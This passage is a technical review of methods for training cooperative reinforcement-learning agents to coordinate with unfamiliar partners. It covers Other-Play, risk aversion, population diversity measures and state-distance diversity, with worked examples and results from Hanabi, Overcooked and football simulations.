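The greedified teams were also compatible at α = 7.5, 7.7 and 7.9. Bob still attached a meaning to the light, but Alice's most probable action was to show him the animal, so these teams never used the light. Greedified teams can therefore become compatible at a lower α than the original policies.

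If showing the animal costs 8 instead of 3, the best symmetric policy still shows it, for a return of 2. But the teams above the threshold ended the game at once and earned 1, because Bob still made mistakes during training. At α = 8, even after seeing the animal, he guesses correctly only about 71% of the time, declines 23% of the time and guesses wrongly 6% of the time. This earns about 6.76 on average, which is less than the cost of showing him the animal.

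| Alice's choice | Expected return with Bob as trained at α = 8 | Return if Bob always answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Show the animal for 3** | 3.76 | 7 |
| **Show the animal for 8** | −1.24 | 2 |
| **End the game** | 1 | 1 |

At the lower price, Alice's best choice is the same whether or not Bob makes mistakes. At the higher price, Bob's mistakes make it better for her to end the game. Lowering α would make Bob more reliable, but below a calculated threshold of α ≈ 8.0 at either price, the agents would start to use the light as a code. The high-price game therefore has no α at which training alone finds the best symmetric policy.

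### Other-Play

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced along with the ten-lever game, aims for symmetric policies directly. It looks for the joint policy that does best if one agent's policy is relabelled at random:

maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ

The training program draws a separate relabelling for each agent at the start of every episode. In the ten-lever game, this shuffles the nine best levers differently for the two agents. An agent with a fixed preference among them then matches its partner only one time in nine, so the agents learn to pull the lever worth 0.9. Training with high entropy and then making the policy greedy does not find this solution.

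In XOR, every policy earns ½ under this objective, because relabelling turns each agent's action into a fair coin toss. Other-Play also stayed at chance in Benintendi and colleagues' card game. Other-Play can prevent agents from relying on an arbitrary convention, but it can't make identical options distinguishable.

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the fact that swapping the card colours doesn't change the game. They added Other-Play to two versions of an existing method, one of which also trained agents to predict whether their own cards were playable. Each row of the table covers 12 agents with four network designs.

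| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing method** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **With Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **With card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **With both** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone, but combining them clearly worked best. Shuffling the colours doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. For instance, one agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works equally well however the colours are shuffled.

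The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The test was small, but it shows a benefit with partners who were not trained by the same program. Forkel and colleagues tested their method only with other trained agents.

Other-Play requires a developer to specify the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* proposes learning approximate ones instead, including some that are more than simple relabellings. In Hanabi, policies trained with 11 learned symmetries scored 23.59 under the Other-Play objective, and 23.34 after the researchers applied those symmetries to the policies, so the transformations nearly preserve the policies' quality. However, the procedure may miss some of the game's true symmetries.

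Other-Play can also leave a tie. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives an example with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they pull different ones, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. Relabelling leaves them no way to coordinate at the start, so they choose at random. If they happen to match, they can coordinate in the second round in two ways:

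| Second round after a match | Average return over both rounds |
|---|---|
| **Both repeat their lever** | ½ |
| **Both switch levers** | ½ |
| **One repeats and the other switches** | −½ |

Both "repeat" and "switch" respect the game's symmetries, and Other-Play gives them the same value. In the experiments, separate runs learned each about equally often and then failed to coordinate with each other. A large entropy bonus doesn't solve this either. Choosing at random in both rounds is a fixed point of training for any size of bonus. Above the threshold, training has only one fixed point, so it must be this policy, which earns 0.

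The paper's solution is to train several policies and use a fixed scoring rule to pick one. The rule replaces the original labels in every possible history with neutral ones, then uses a neural network with random weights to assign each history a number. A policy's score is the average of these numbers over the histories it produces. If all developers use the same network and train enough policies, they get compatible agents. With up to 32 policies to choose from, cross-play returns came close to the optimum.

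The paper proves that this method is optimal for its formal version of the problem, but concludes that the formal version fails to capture the intended problem, because developers who can agree on an arbitrary scoring rule could agree on a convention in much the same way. It suggests that agents should instead rely on general principles, such as preferring the simpler policy, which here would favour repeating a lever that worked.

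### Training for strategic risk aversion

A different approach is to make each agent cautious about its partner. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, train each agent against an imaginary adversary that takes the partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's return but pays a cost for departing from the partner's actual policy. If x is the agent's policy and y the partner's, the agent maximises

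min over p of [ U(x, p) + (1/τ) · KL(p, y) ]

Here p is the adversary's policy, U is the agent's expected payoff, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and τ sets the degree of risk aversion. As τ approaches 0, the penalty for departing from the partner's policy becomes so large that the adversary copies the partner, and the agent maximises its ordinary expected payoff. A large τ makes the agent prepare for worse behaviour. The full method also adds an entropy bonus.

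The main aim is to prevent free-riding, in which one agent leaves the work to the other. In an example from the paper, both agents receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces an agent's own reward by 0.4. Suppose the partner works 90% of the time. An agent then gets 0.9 on average if it doesn't work and a certain 0.6 if it does. With τ = 10, the agent values the gamble of not working at only about 0.23, so it prefers to work.

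Qu and colleagues prove that, in symmetric two-player games of this kind, enough risk aversion rules out any equilibrium in which the agents' costs differ by more than a chosen amount. The agents have private costs, so these games are not strictly cooperative. Neither is the paper's version of Overcooked, where agents incur a cost for each move and collision. All 30 ordinary runs of it ended in free-riding, and returns fell sharply when the researchers mixed the teams. Risk-averse agents shared the work and performed about as well with new partners as with their own.

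Their method also reduced the loss with new partners in a pursuit game, a warehouse with several robots and a small version of Hanabi. The method takes roughly twice the training time for the same amount of experience. In Overcooked and the pursuit game, changing the entropy coefficient alone did not make ordinary agents reliable with new partners. This doesn't contradict the Overcooked results of Forkel and colleagues, who used a shared reward. The small Hanabi test doesn't compare the two approaches, because both kinds of agent had an entropy coefficient of only 0.001.

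Risk aversion doesn't determine which of several equally good conventions a team learns. Suppose an XOR team with no entropy bonus always plays (1, 2). The divergence in the formula is infinite if the adversary takes an action that the partner never takes, so the adversary has to copy the partner exactly, whatever the value of τ. Neither agent then has a reason to change. The same holds for (2, 1), so separately trained teams can still end up with opposite conventions.

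## How does training a varied set of policies help an agent work with strangers?

Other-Play and a large entropy bonus are meant to make every training run produce the same convention. Another approach is to prepare an agent for partners that follow different conventions. The developer first trains a population, a set of policies for the same game, and then trains one more agent to play well with all of them. Only this last agent plays with strangers, a task called zero-shot coordination because the agent gets no practice with a new partner.

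Suppose the population has n members π₁, …, πₙ. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, write the final agent's objective as its average return with a randomly chosen member:

maximise over β: (1/n) Σᵢ J(β, πᵢ)

Here β is the final agent's policy, and J(β, πᵢ) is the expected return when β plays with πᵢ. A policy that maximises the average of this return over the population is a best response to the population.

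How much a best response gains depends on the game. In a single round of XOR, an agent that faces both conventions equally often averages ½ whatever it does, because it must act before learning anything about its partner. Over ten rounds, an agent that switches after a first failure averages 9.5, as in the earlier example. Training a best response can help if the agent can find out which convention its partner follows, or if some behaviour suits several conventions at once.

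The population also has to contain the conventions. If each XOR convention emerges in half of training runs, n separately trained teams all share one convention with probability 2/2ⁿ, which is ½ for two teams and 1/16 for five. The problem can be worse in larger games. In Overcooked, two cooks put onions in pots, wait for the soup, and serve it. Teiletche and colleagues found that populations trained from different seeds consisted mostly of agents that fetched onions. The best responses to these populations never put an onion in a pot when they played with new partners, and they scored zero with some of them.

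### The entropy of a mixture

A measure of a population's variety follows from trajectory entropy. Let pᵢ be the distribution over trajectories that team i produces, and let p̄ be the average of these distributions. Drawing one team at random for each episode produces trajectories with distribution p̄, whose entropy is

H(p̄) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ pᵢ(τ) log p̄(τ)

Replacing log p̄(τ) with log pᵢ(τ) − log( pᵢ(τ)/p̄(τ) ) splits this into two parts:

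H(p̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ, p̄)

The first part is the teams' average entropy. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if all the teams behave identically. It is at most log n, because pᵢ makes up 1/n of the mixture, so pᵢ(τ)/p̄(τ) is at most n. It reaches log n if no two teams ever produce the same trajectory.

| Two XOR teams | Average entropy | Divergence | Entropy of the mixture |
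|---|---|---|---|
| **Same convention** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Opposite conventions** | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| **Both use a shared coin in the same way** | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| **Both toss separate coins** | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

Teams that never randomise can therefore form a varied population. In the four-agent permutation game, 24 deterministic teams that each play a different solution have a mixture entropy of log 24, the same as that of a central controller that plays every solution equally often. The limit from the box argument applies to what each team of independent agents can cover, not to the population as a whole. The number of teams limits the population's divergence, which cannot exceed log 5 ≈ 1.61 for five teams.

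Randomness in the game raises trajectory entropy but does not by itself raise the divergence, because the game's own probabilities appear in both pᵢ and p̄ and cancel in the ratio. If every team always takes the noisy action from the earlier example, each team's trajectory entropy is log 8, but the divergence between the teams is 0. The divergence equals the mutual information between the trajectory and the index of the team that produced it. Mahajan and colleagues rewarded the same kind of quantity, with a shared signal in place of the team's index.

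### Trajectory Diversity

Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, added a divergence of this kind to the training objective. Their method trains the population and the best response together by minimising

L = −[ Σᵢ ( J(β, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ) ) + J(β, β) + w · JSD_γ(π₁, …, πₙ) ]

The term J(πᵢ, πᵢ) rewards each member for its self-play return, which discourages behaviour that is different but useless. J(β, πᵢ) rewards the best response and the member for playing well together. J(β, β) is the best response's self-play return, and w sets the weight of the diversity term.

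To define that term, Lupu and colleagues first compute a local action kernel for each member i and step t:

dᵢ,ₜ(τ) = Πᵤ πᵢ(aᵤ | sᵤ)^(γ^|t−u|)

The product runs over all steps u of the trajectory. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the discount on rewards. It makes actions count for less the further they are from step t. With d̄ₜ as the average kernel over the members and T as the number of steps, the diversity term is

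JSD_γ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ pᵢ(τ) · (1/T) Σₜ log( dᵢ,ₜ(τ) / d̄ₜ(τ) )

If γ = 1, every exponent is 1, so the kernel is the probability of all the actions in the episode and the formula gives exactly the Jensen-Shannon divergence between trajectories. If γ = 0, only the action at step t counts, so the formula compares the policies one step at a time.

Suppose two policies act identically except at the first of ten steps, where each gives its own preferred action a probability of 0.99 and the other's 0.01. The diversity term is 0.64 for γ = 1, 0.21 for γ = 0.5 and 0.06 for γ = 0. Lupu and colleagues introduced γ for games with many nearly identical optimal policies. Without it, changing one unimportant action in a long episode could bring the term close to its maximum of log n.

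However, a smaller γ does not distinguish an unimportant action from an important one. If the first step decides between two routes and both policies then walk straight ahead, the three values are the same as for a meaningless gesture. The discount also works only if the policies are somewhat random. If each policy gives the other's action a probability of exactly 0, any γ above 0 yields the full 0.69, because every positive power of 0 is 0.

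### A game with one convention that suits strangers

Lupu and colleagues tested the method on a one-step game in which player 1 picks one of ten rows and player 2 picks one of ten columns. The players earn 1 if they pick row 1 or 2 with column 1. They also earn 1 if they pick the same number from 3 to 10, and 0.02 if their numbers are both in that range and differ by one. Every other combination earns 0.

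The cells where rows 1 and 2 cross column 1 form the game's largest all-optimal box. One member of the population can play (1, 1) and another (2, 1), so they differ as much as two policies can, and a best response that uses row 1 or 2 and column 1 earns 1 with both. With any other pair of different conventions, a best response fails with at least one member in at least one role. The diversity term therefore steers training towards the box. Without it, the whole population and the best response can settle on any one convention and still earn the full reward.

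The experiment trained 50 populations of two members with the diversity term, 50 without it, and 50 individual agents. All three kinds of training reached the best return in self-play. Only the best responses to diverse populations did as well in cross-play as in self-play. The other two groups scored slightly above chance in cross-play and did not differ significantly from each other.

The diversity term helped because it led separate runs to the same flexible solution, so it served much the same purpose as Other-Play. This success did not require covering every convention. A best response that plays row 1 and column 1 would still fail with a partner committed to row 5 and column 5.

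The results in two-player Hanabi follow the same pattern. All the agents in this table also used Other-Play.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual agents** | 24.24 | 23.65 |
| **Best response to an ordinary population** | 24.17 | 23.66 |
| **Best response to a population with the diversity term** | 24.22 | 24.09 |

Lupu and colleagues report uncertainties of at most 0.07 for the cross-play scores, so the gain of 0.43 is unlikely to be noise. The middle row is the important comparison because it shows that training with several partners did not improve the score without the diversity term. Forkel and colleagues have since reached a higher score, 24.45, using a tuned entropy bonus and no population.

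### Maximum Entropy Population training

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, measure variety in each state instead of over whole trajectories. Let π̄(a | s) be the average probability that the population's members give to action a in state s. The population entropy is

PE(s) = H( π̄(· | s) )

Each member plays with a copy of itself and receives the reward r(s, a) − α log π̄(a | s) at each step. The second term is a bonus for actions that the population as a whole rarely takes.

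The method's designers started from a different quantity, population diversity. It adds the members' average action entropy to the average Kullback-Leibler divergence over all pairs of members. Computing it takes about n² comparisons, and it can be infinite. Population entropy takes about n steps and can never exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. Zhao and colleagues prove that it is a lower bound on population diversity, and the difference has a simple form:

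PD(s) − PE(s) = (1/n) Σⱼ KL( π̄(· | s), πⱼ(· | s) ) ≥ 0

For two agents that always take opposite actions in XOR, population diversity is infinite and population entropy is log 2.

Population entropy has a drawback that follows from the mixture identity. It equals the members' average action entropy plus the divergence between them, and the bonus rewards both equally. Two agents that toss coins have the same population entropy as two agents that always take opposite actions. Measurements by Zhao and colleagues in five Overcooked kitchens suggest how far this can go:

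| Kitchen | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.70 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.79 |

A cook has six actions, so the entropy over them can be at most log 6, or 1.79. In Counter Circuit, the population trained with the largest bonus therefore took all six actions equally often on average, as a group of random players would. For the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used α = 0.01 in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where they used 0.04. At 0.01, the entropy rose only a little, and in Coordination Ring it fell.

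The second half of the method trains the best response mostly with difficult partners, because an agent trained to maximize its average score can end up scoring badly with a minority of them. If three members of an XOR population always play action 1 and one always plays action 2, the best response is to always play action 2, which earns 0 with the fourth member. Zhao and colleagues rank the partners by how poorly the agent scores with them and draw each with probability proportional to its rank cubed. Their population has five agents, each saved at three stages of training. The hardest of the 15 partners comes up in about 23% of draws, compared with 7% under uniform sampling.

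The agents played with a human proxy, a network trained to imitate recorded human play. Over five seeds, the method scored higher in all five kitchens than self-play, Trajectory Diversity and three other population methods. Removing either the entropy bonus or the preference for difficult partners lowered the scores. With people recruited online, the method had the highest average score across the kitchens, about as high as pairs of humans. The human scores for self-play and one of the population methods came from an earlier study, so those comparisons are less direct.

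The agents' behaviour fits the idea of learning several conventions. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks move around a central counter, agents from the earlier study had learned to deliver soup in only one direction. The new agent could deliver it in either direction, depending on where the human stood.

The theory guarantees little about how well the agent will do with human partners. Suppose the agent earns a reward of at least C with every member of the population, and a person's action probabilities are always within a fraction ε of some member's. Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent then earns more than C(1 − ε)ᵀ with that person, where T is the number of steps. Their games last 400 steps, so even with ε = 0.01, the guaranteed reward is less than 2% of C.

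### Populations trained on different rewards

Tang and colleagues randomised rewards to find better equilibria, whereas Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, vary rewards to prepare an agent for strangers. Developers often add small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an ingredient in a pot, and the amounts may vary between developers. Powell and colleagues trained ten populations with Trajectory Diversity, each with its own set of six reward weights. The agent chose every action by a vote among the ten resulting best responses. The researchers tested it with partners trained by an ordinary method with unknown, randomly chosen weights.

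The table gives the scores for completed orders in three Overcooked kitchens. The spread is the average standard deviation of the weights, which ranged from 0 to 10.

| Training | Spread | Random3 | Random0 Medium | Unident S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One population** | | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| **Ten populations, same weights** | 0 | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| **Ten, random weights** | 3.24 | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
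| **Ten, weights from a language model** | 3.06 | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| **Ten, weights spread evenly over the range** | 2.95 | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| **Ten, weights predicted to score well** | 2.29 | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

The two best ways of choosing weights improved on ten populations with identical weights by 62.2% to 119.2%, but voting alone had already multiplied the score of a single population by between 1.6 and 3.3. More spread did not mean a higher score. Random weights had the largest spread, but of the four selection methods they scored lowest in two kitchens and second lowest in the other, where the language model's weights did slightly worse. The weights predicted to score well had the smallest spread and scored highest in two kitchens. Powell and colleagues conclude that diversity is useful but not the only important factor. However, they measured the diversity of the rewards,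 and different weights can lead to the same behaviour.

### New partners in new kitchens

A developer can also vary the environment. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained one policy in self-play over a huge number of randomly generated layouts, without a population. In one of their tests, which is close to XOR, two agents on a grid must go to different goal cells, and each can see the other move. When the starting positions and goals changed in every episode, separately trained agents scored 0.931 together on a layout they had never seen, compared with the 0.955 that a perfectly responsive agent would have scored. Agents trained only on that layout did worse there with new partners, even if they had trained with a population. In Overcooked, people also cooperated more successfully with agents trained on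 varied layouts than with agents from population training.

Training on varied layouts favours rules that depend on the situation, because a fixed habit such as "red goes up" is of little use when the goals keep moving. But varied layouts do not always remove conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, using a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents trained on many layouts coped with new layouts but scored lower with new partners.

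Cross-Environment Co-Play varies both the layouts and the partners. It first trains several self-play agents on random layouts and saves each at early, middle and late stages of training. It then trains the final agent with these saved agents as partners, again on random layouts. The final agent also learns to predict the next state, which requires anticipating what its partner will do. In the meeting game with new layouts and new partners, it scored about twice as high as the agent trained on varied layouts alone.

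In the human test, 73 people each played 200 steps of Overcooked with six kinds of agent in random order. Each person used one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Agents trained with the new method had a significantly higher average return than all five alternatives, although they had never trained in either kitchen. Participants also rated them more adaptable and less frustrating.

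Zhang and colleagues then measured how varied the training partners were by averaging the Jensen-Shannon divergence between eight members' action probabilities over the states that the population visited. The figures in brackets are the divergence between the two most similar members. Fictitious Co-Play relies on different seeds and stages of training, while CoMeDi trains members to be incompatible with one another.

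| Method | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | All five kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cross-Environment Co-Play** | 0.245 (0.089) | 0.334 (0.131) | 0.299 (0.089) |
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | 0.384 (0.152) | 0.377 (0.137) | 0.309 (0.067) |
| **Maximum Entropy Population** | 0.409 (0.124) | 0.366 (0.136) | 0.336 (0.005) |
| **CoMeDi** | 0.456 (0.169) | 0.493 (0.179) | 0.429 (0.079) |

The most successful method had the least varied population. Zhang and colleagues point out that, across all five kitchens combined, its two most similar members were further apart than those of the other populations. But in the two kitchens where people played, this population scored lowest on both measures.

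A higher divergence between partners therefore cannot explain the better results with people. The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from variety, because the methods differ in several ways and each population's divergence was computed from the states it visited. The layouts and the prediction task also contributed. Removing next-state prediction clearly lowered the cross-play scores. The self-play agent trained on varied layouts lacked both the prediction task and the varied partners, so the human test doesn't isolate the effect of the partners.

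### Conventions or unfamiliar states?

A varied population also exposes an agent to states it would never reach with a copy of itself. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from that of learning other conventions. Ten times during training, they let ten agents play in all possible pairings, saved every tenth state, and started further self-play from the saved states. Each agent trained only with copies of itself, but had to continue from states that mismatched pairs had created.

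| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play score | Ordinary cross-play score | Self-play score with added states | Cross-play score with added states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the other two standard kitchens, ordinary agents already did almost as well in cross-play as in self-play. In these three, the added states more than doubled two of the cross-play scores and nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. Much of the failure with strangers in Overcooked therefore came from unfamiliar states rather than incompatible conventions.

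A small game from the same study shows the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always tell which animal it is. Bobs trained in self-play learned only the bulbs that their own Alice used, and failed with other partners. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner. That training used a single policy, so its population had a divergence of 0, and all the variety Bob needed came from Alice's randomness.

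The number of different partners still matters, as Teiletche and colleagues showed by varying it while keeping the amount of training fixed. They asked a language model to describe different ways of playing Overcooked and to write each one as a program. Each population had eight members, which were copies of one to eight different programs. For each number of different programs, they generated five populations and tested the resulting agents with scripted partners that the agents had not trained with.

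Agents trained with one or two different programs all scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more programs, the average score with the worst partner rose sharply, reaching as much as 39. Adding the fourth program raised the average score over all partners by 34%, and further programs added little. This is good evidence that variety helps, but some of the gain may come from the new states each program brings, or from the added chance that one of the programs resembles a test partner. The study involved no human players.

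Lupu and colleagues' experiments, which compare populations trained with and without the diversity term, provide the strongest evidence for the term itself. But it is unclear from the Hanabi scores whether the best response gained from meeting other conventions or from seeing more states. Results from Gessler and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues suggest that useful experience matters more than high divergence in Overcooked. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) object that divergence measures ignore the task's reward and can count trivially different routes as diverse.

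But covering more states is not enough in every game. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only some cooks can see the recipe, so the others must infer it from their partners' actions. Agents trained with added states still coordinated poorly there, because being familiar with a state does not help a cook interpret its partner's signals.

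## When do different trajectories not mean different strategies?

Trajectory entropy depends only on how probable each trajectory is, regardless of how similar the trajectories are. Likewise, if two teams each repeat a single trajectory, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is log 2 even if the two trajectories differ in only one action. A team that varies one strategy in many ways can therefore look more diverse than a team with two strategies.

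### Ten sequences against one

Suppose a team can earn a reward of 1 with either of two strategies. Ten equivalent action sequences carry out the first strategy, for instance because it includes one pause that the team can take at any of ten moments. Only one sequence carries out the second strategy, and every other sequence earns 0.

If we ignore failures, a maximum-entropy controller plays all 11 sequences equally often, so it plays the first mode ten times as often as the second. The table compares this policy with three others.

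| Policy | Episodes in the second mode | Trajectory entropy |
|---|---|---|
| **All 11 sequences equally often** | 9% | 2.40 |
| **Only the first mode, all ten sequences** | 0% | 2.30 |
| **Each mode half the time, all sequences** | 50% | 1.84 |
| **Each mode half the time, one sequence each** | 50% | 0.69 |

A team that never uses the second mode has a higher entropy than a team that divides its episodes evenly between the two. The chain rule shows why:

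H(trajectory) = H(mode) + H(trajectory | mode)

In the first row of the table, the choice of mode contributes 0.30 nats and the choice among equivalent sequences contributes 2.09. Similarly, only one of the four bits in the repeated XOR game came from the choice of convention.

The second mode would need a return α log 10 higher than the first mode's to get half of the controller's weight. For α = 0.25, the difference is 0.58, so the second mode would have to earn 1.58.

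A varied population can also miss the second mode. Two deterministic teams that play different sequences always have the maximum divergence of log 2, but in 45 of the 55 possible pairs of sequences, both teams use the first mode. Even ten teams with the maximum divergence of log 10 could all be using the first mode.

If a designer can label each trajectory with its mode, the entropy of the labels measures diversity across modes and ignores variation within them. Usually nobody knows the modes in advance, so a better measure needs some other information about which trajectories share a mode.

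Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh built a game of this kind for *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. In Blind Bandits, two players each move left or right three times without seeing the other's moves. The team earns S if player 1 starts with left and player 2 finishes with left, which happens in 16 of the 64 joint sequences. It earns G in only one sequence, where player 1 starts with right, player 2 finishes with right and all the other moves are left. The rest earn 0.

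Early in training, when both players move at random, starting with left earns S/2 on average and starting with right earns G/32. Learning therefore favours S unless G is more than 16 times S. The researchers trained pairs of teams with a bonus for having different action probabilities from each other. Over ten seeds, both teams almost always learned sequences worth S. A larger bonus occasionally led teams to sequences worth G but made training less stable.

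The 16 sequences worth S form a box, so any player 1 that starts with left succeeds with any player 2 that finishes with left. In Lupu and colleagues' game, a diversity term helped players who had not trained together by steering teams towards the largest box. In Blind Bandits, a similar effect keeps the population from finding the other solution.

### Two routes on a grid

In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) give an example in which measures of action differences rank the similarity of routes incorrectly. An agent walks from the top left to the bottom right of a five-by-five grid. Two of its optimal routes zigzag along the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. Most people would call the two diagonal routes similar.

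| Measure | Two diagonal routes | A diagonal route and the edge route |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judgement** | small | large |
| **Kullback-Leibler divergence of actions** | ∞ | ∞ |
| **Jensen-Shannon divergence of trajectories** | log 2 | log 2 |
| **Share of visited cells with different actions** | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| **Distance between action vectors** | √7 ≈ 2.6 | 1 |
| **Distance between position vectors** | 2√2 ≈ 2.8 | 2√6 ≈ 4.9 |
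| **Earth mover's distance between positions** | 5.7 | 11.3 |

The diagonal routes separate and rejoin four times, so the agent chooses differently in many cells but is never more than one diagonal step from the other route. The edge route leaves the diagonal at the start, and few later choices differ. Two of the action-based measures cannot distinguish the pairs, and the other two rank them in the wrong order. The fourth row corresponds to Trajectory Diversity with γ = 0, so discounting distant actions doesn't correct the ranking here.

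The values 1/8 and 1 depend partly on what each policy would do in cells it never reaches. Fu and colleagues assumed that the policies agree there. A different assumption would change both values, but not the infinite divergence or the log 2.

Comparing how often the agent visits each cell is not enough either. If two routes have no cells in common, the comparison gives the same result whether they run side by side or along opposite edges.

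### The idle footballer

In a football simulation, a defender may stand far from the ball while teammates attack. The defender's actions have no effect on the attack, but they still count towards the trajectory entropy. If the defender picks between two useless actions with equal probability at each of 100 steps, the entropy rises by 100 × log 2 ≈ 69 nats. If the team picks between two attacks with a single coin toss, the entropy rises by only 0.69 nats. When training rewards action diversity, most of the bonus can therefore come from the defender's useless actions.

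*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu et al., 2023) makes the same point with a walking robot that chooses one moment to wiggle a finger. Each choice produces a different trajectory, but the robot's walk stays the same.

### Measuring the distance between states

The remedy that Fu and colleagues propose is to compare where the policies take the game. For policies π and ρ, they define

D(π, ρ) = E[ g( d(s, s′) ) ]

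Here s is a state that π visits, s′ is a state that ρ visits, d is the distance between them, and g is a monotonic function of d. The definition doesn't specify how to pair the states. One version uses the Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance, which pairs them to minimize the average distance. The other averages −exp(−d²/2σ²) over all pairs, so distances much larger than σ all count about the same.

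Their algorithm trains policies one after another. The first policy maximises only the return. Each later policy maximises the return while keeping its distance D from every earlier policy at or above a threshold δ. The algorithm raises the weight on this constraint while the new policy is too close to an earlier one and lowers it once the distance is sufficient.

When policies are learned one at a time, the first can rule out a better set. Suppose policies are points between 0 and 1. The two ends earn 1, the midpoint earns 1.1, and all other points earn 0. A developer wants two policies at least 1 apart. Choosing both together gives the two ends, for a total of 2, but choosing one at a time gives the midpoint first, which leaves no point far enough away. If the required distance is only ½, learning one at a time gives the midpoint and one end, for a total of 2.1.

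Fu and colleagues prove that if D is a metric, policies learned in sequence with threshold δ/2 have a total return at least as high as the best jointly chosen set of the same size with threshold δ. The proof ranks the policies in each set by return. Suppose the N-th policy in the joint set had a higher return than the N-th policy learned in sequence. Then each of the first N joint policies would also have a higher return than that policy. Sequential learning could have passed them over only if each was less than δ/2 from one of the N − 1 policies already learned. Two of the N must then be less than δ/2 from the same policy, and hence less than δ from each other, which contradicts the joint set's threshold.

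The theorem assumes that each training run finds the best policy that meets the requirement, and that the distance used is a true metric, with a distance of 0 between identical policies. The Wasserstein distance is a true metric, but the exponential version is not. In practice, sequential learning also made exploration easier. When an agent had to find five landmarks, sequential learning found 4.5 on average over six seeds, and joint learning found 2.2.

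### Strategies found in football

The football test used three scenarios, with four policies per run and three seeds. The researchers counted each distinct order in which players had the ball as a separate strategy. The table gives the average counts.

| Scenario | Wasserstein distance | Exponential version | Action-based measure | Different seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three attackers, one defender** | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
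| **Counterattack** | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| **Corner** | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the action-based and Wasserstein columns, which differ only in the measure used in training. Distance between states helped most with eleven players, as expected from the idle-footballer argument. Adding the players' actions to the states in the exponential version lowered the number of strategies found from 3.3 to 2.3 in the counterattack and from 2.7 to 1.0 in the corner scenario, but made no difference with three attackers. In that scenario, different seeds alone found nearly as many strategies, though the gap was clearer with a population of ten, at 5.7 strategies against 3.7 for the best competing method.

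One of the strategies was the "one-two", in which a player passes to a teammate, runs past the defender and gets the ball back. No competing method found it in any run. The four corner strategies in the paper's example won 78%, 57%, 56% and 31% of episodes, so a count of distinct strategies can include some that are not optimal.

The experiment also showed that state entropy can be higher for a population with less varied strategies. In the counterattack, one population had four different passing patterns, while another always passed to the same player. A nearest-neighbour estimate of state entropy was higher for the repetitive population (0.0397) than for the varied one (0.0378), because shooting from different positions spread out the states more than passing to different players did.

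To measure the distance between states, a designer must choose which features count and on what scale. The football measure used only the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. Fu and colleagues warn that if other features are included, policies may differ only in irrelevant ones, although adding random noise to the input did not reduce the count with three attackers. Policies can also differ in an important way when the distance between their states is small. In the game where Alice signals an animal to Bob with a light, switching the meaning of "on" changes only one feature of the state but ruins the result with a partner who uses the opposite code.

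### Compatibility as a measure

With cross-play return as the measure, two teams count as different only if they score badly after swapping members, so differences that don't affect teamwork drop out. For n teams, a common training objective is to maximise

Σᵢ [ J(πᵢ) − λ/(n − 1) · Σⱼ XP(πᵢ, πⱼ) ]

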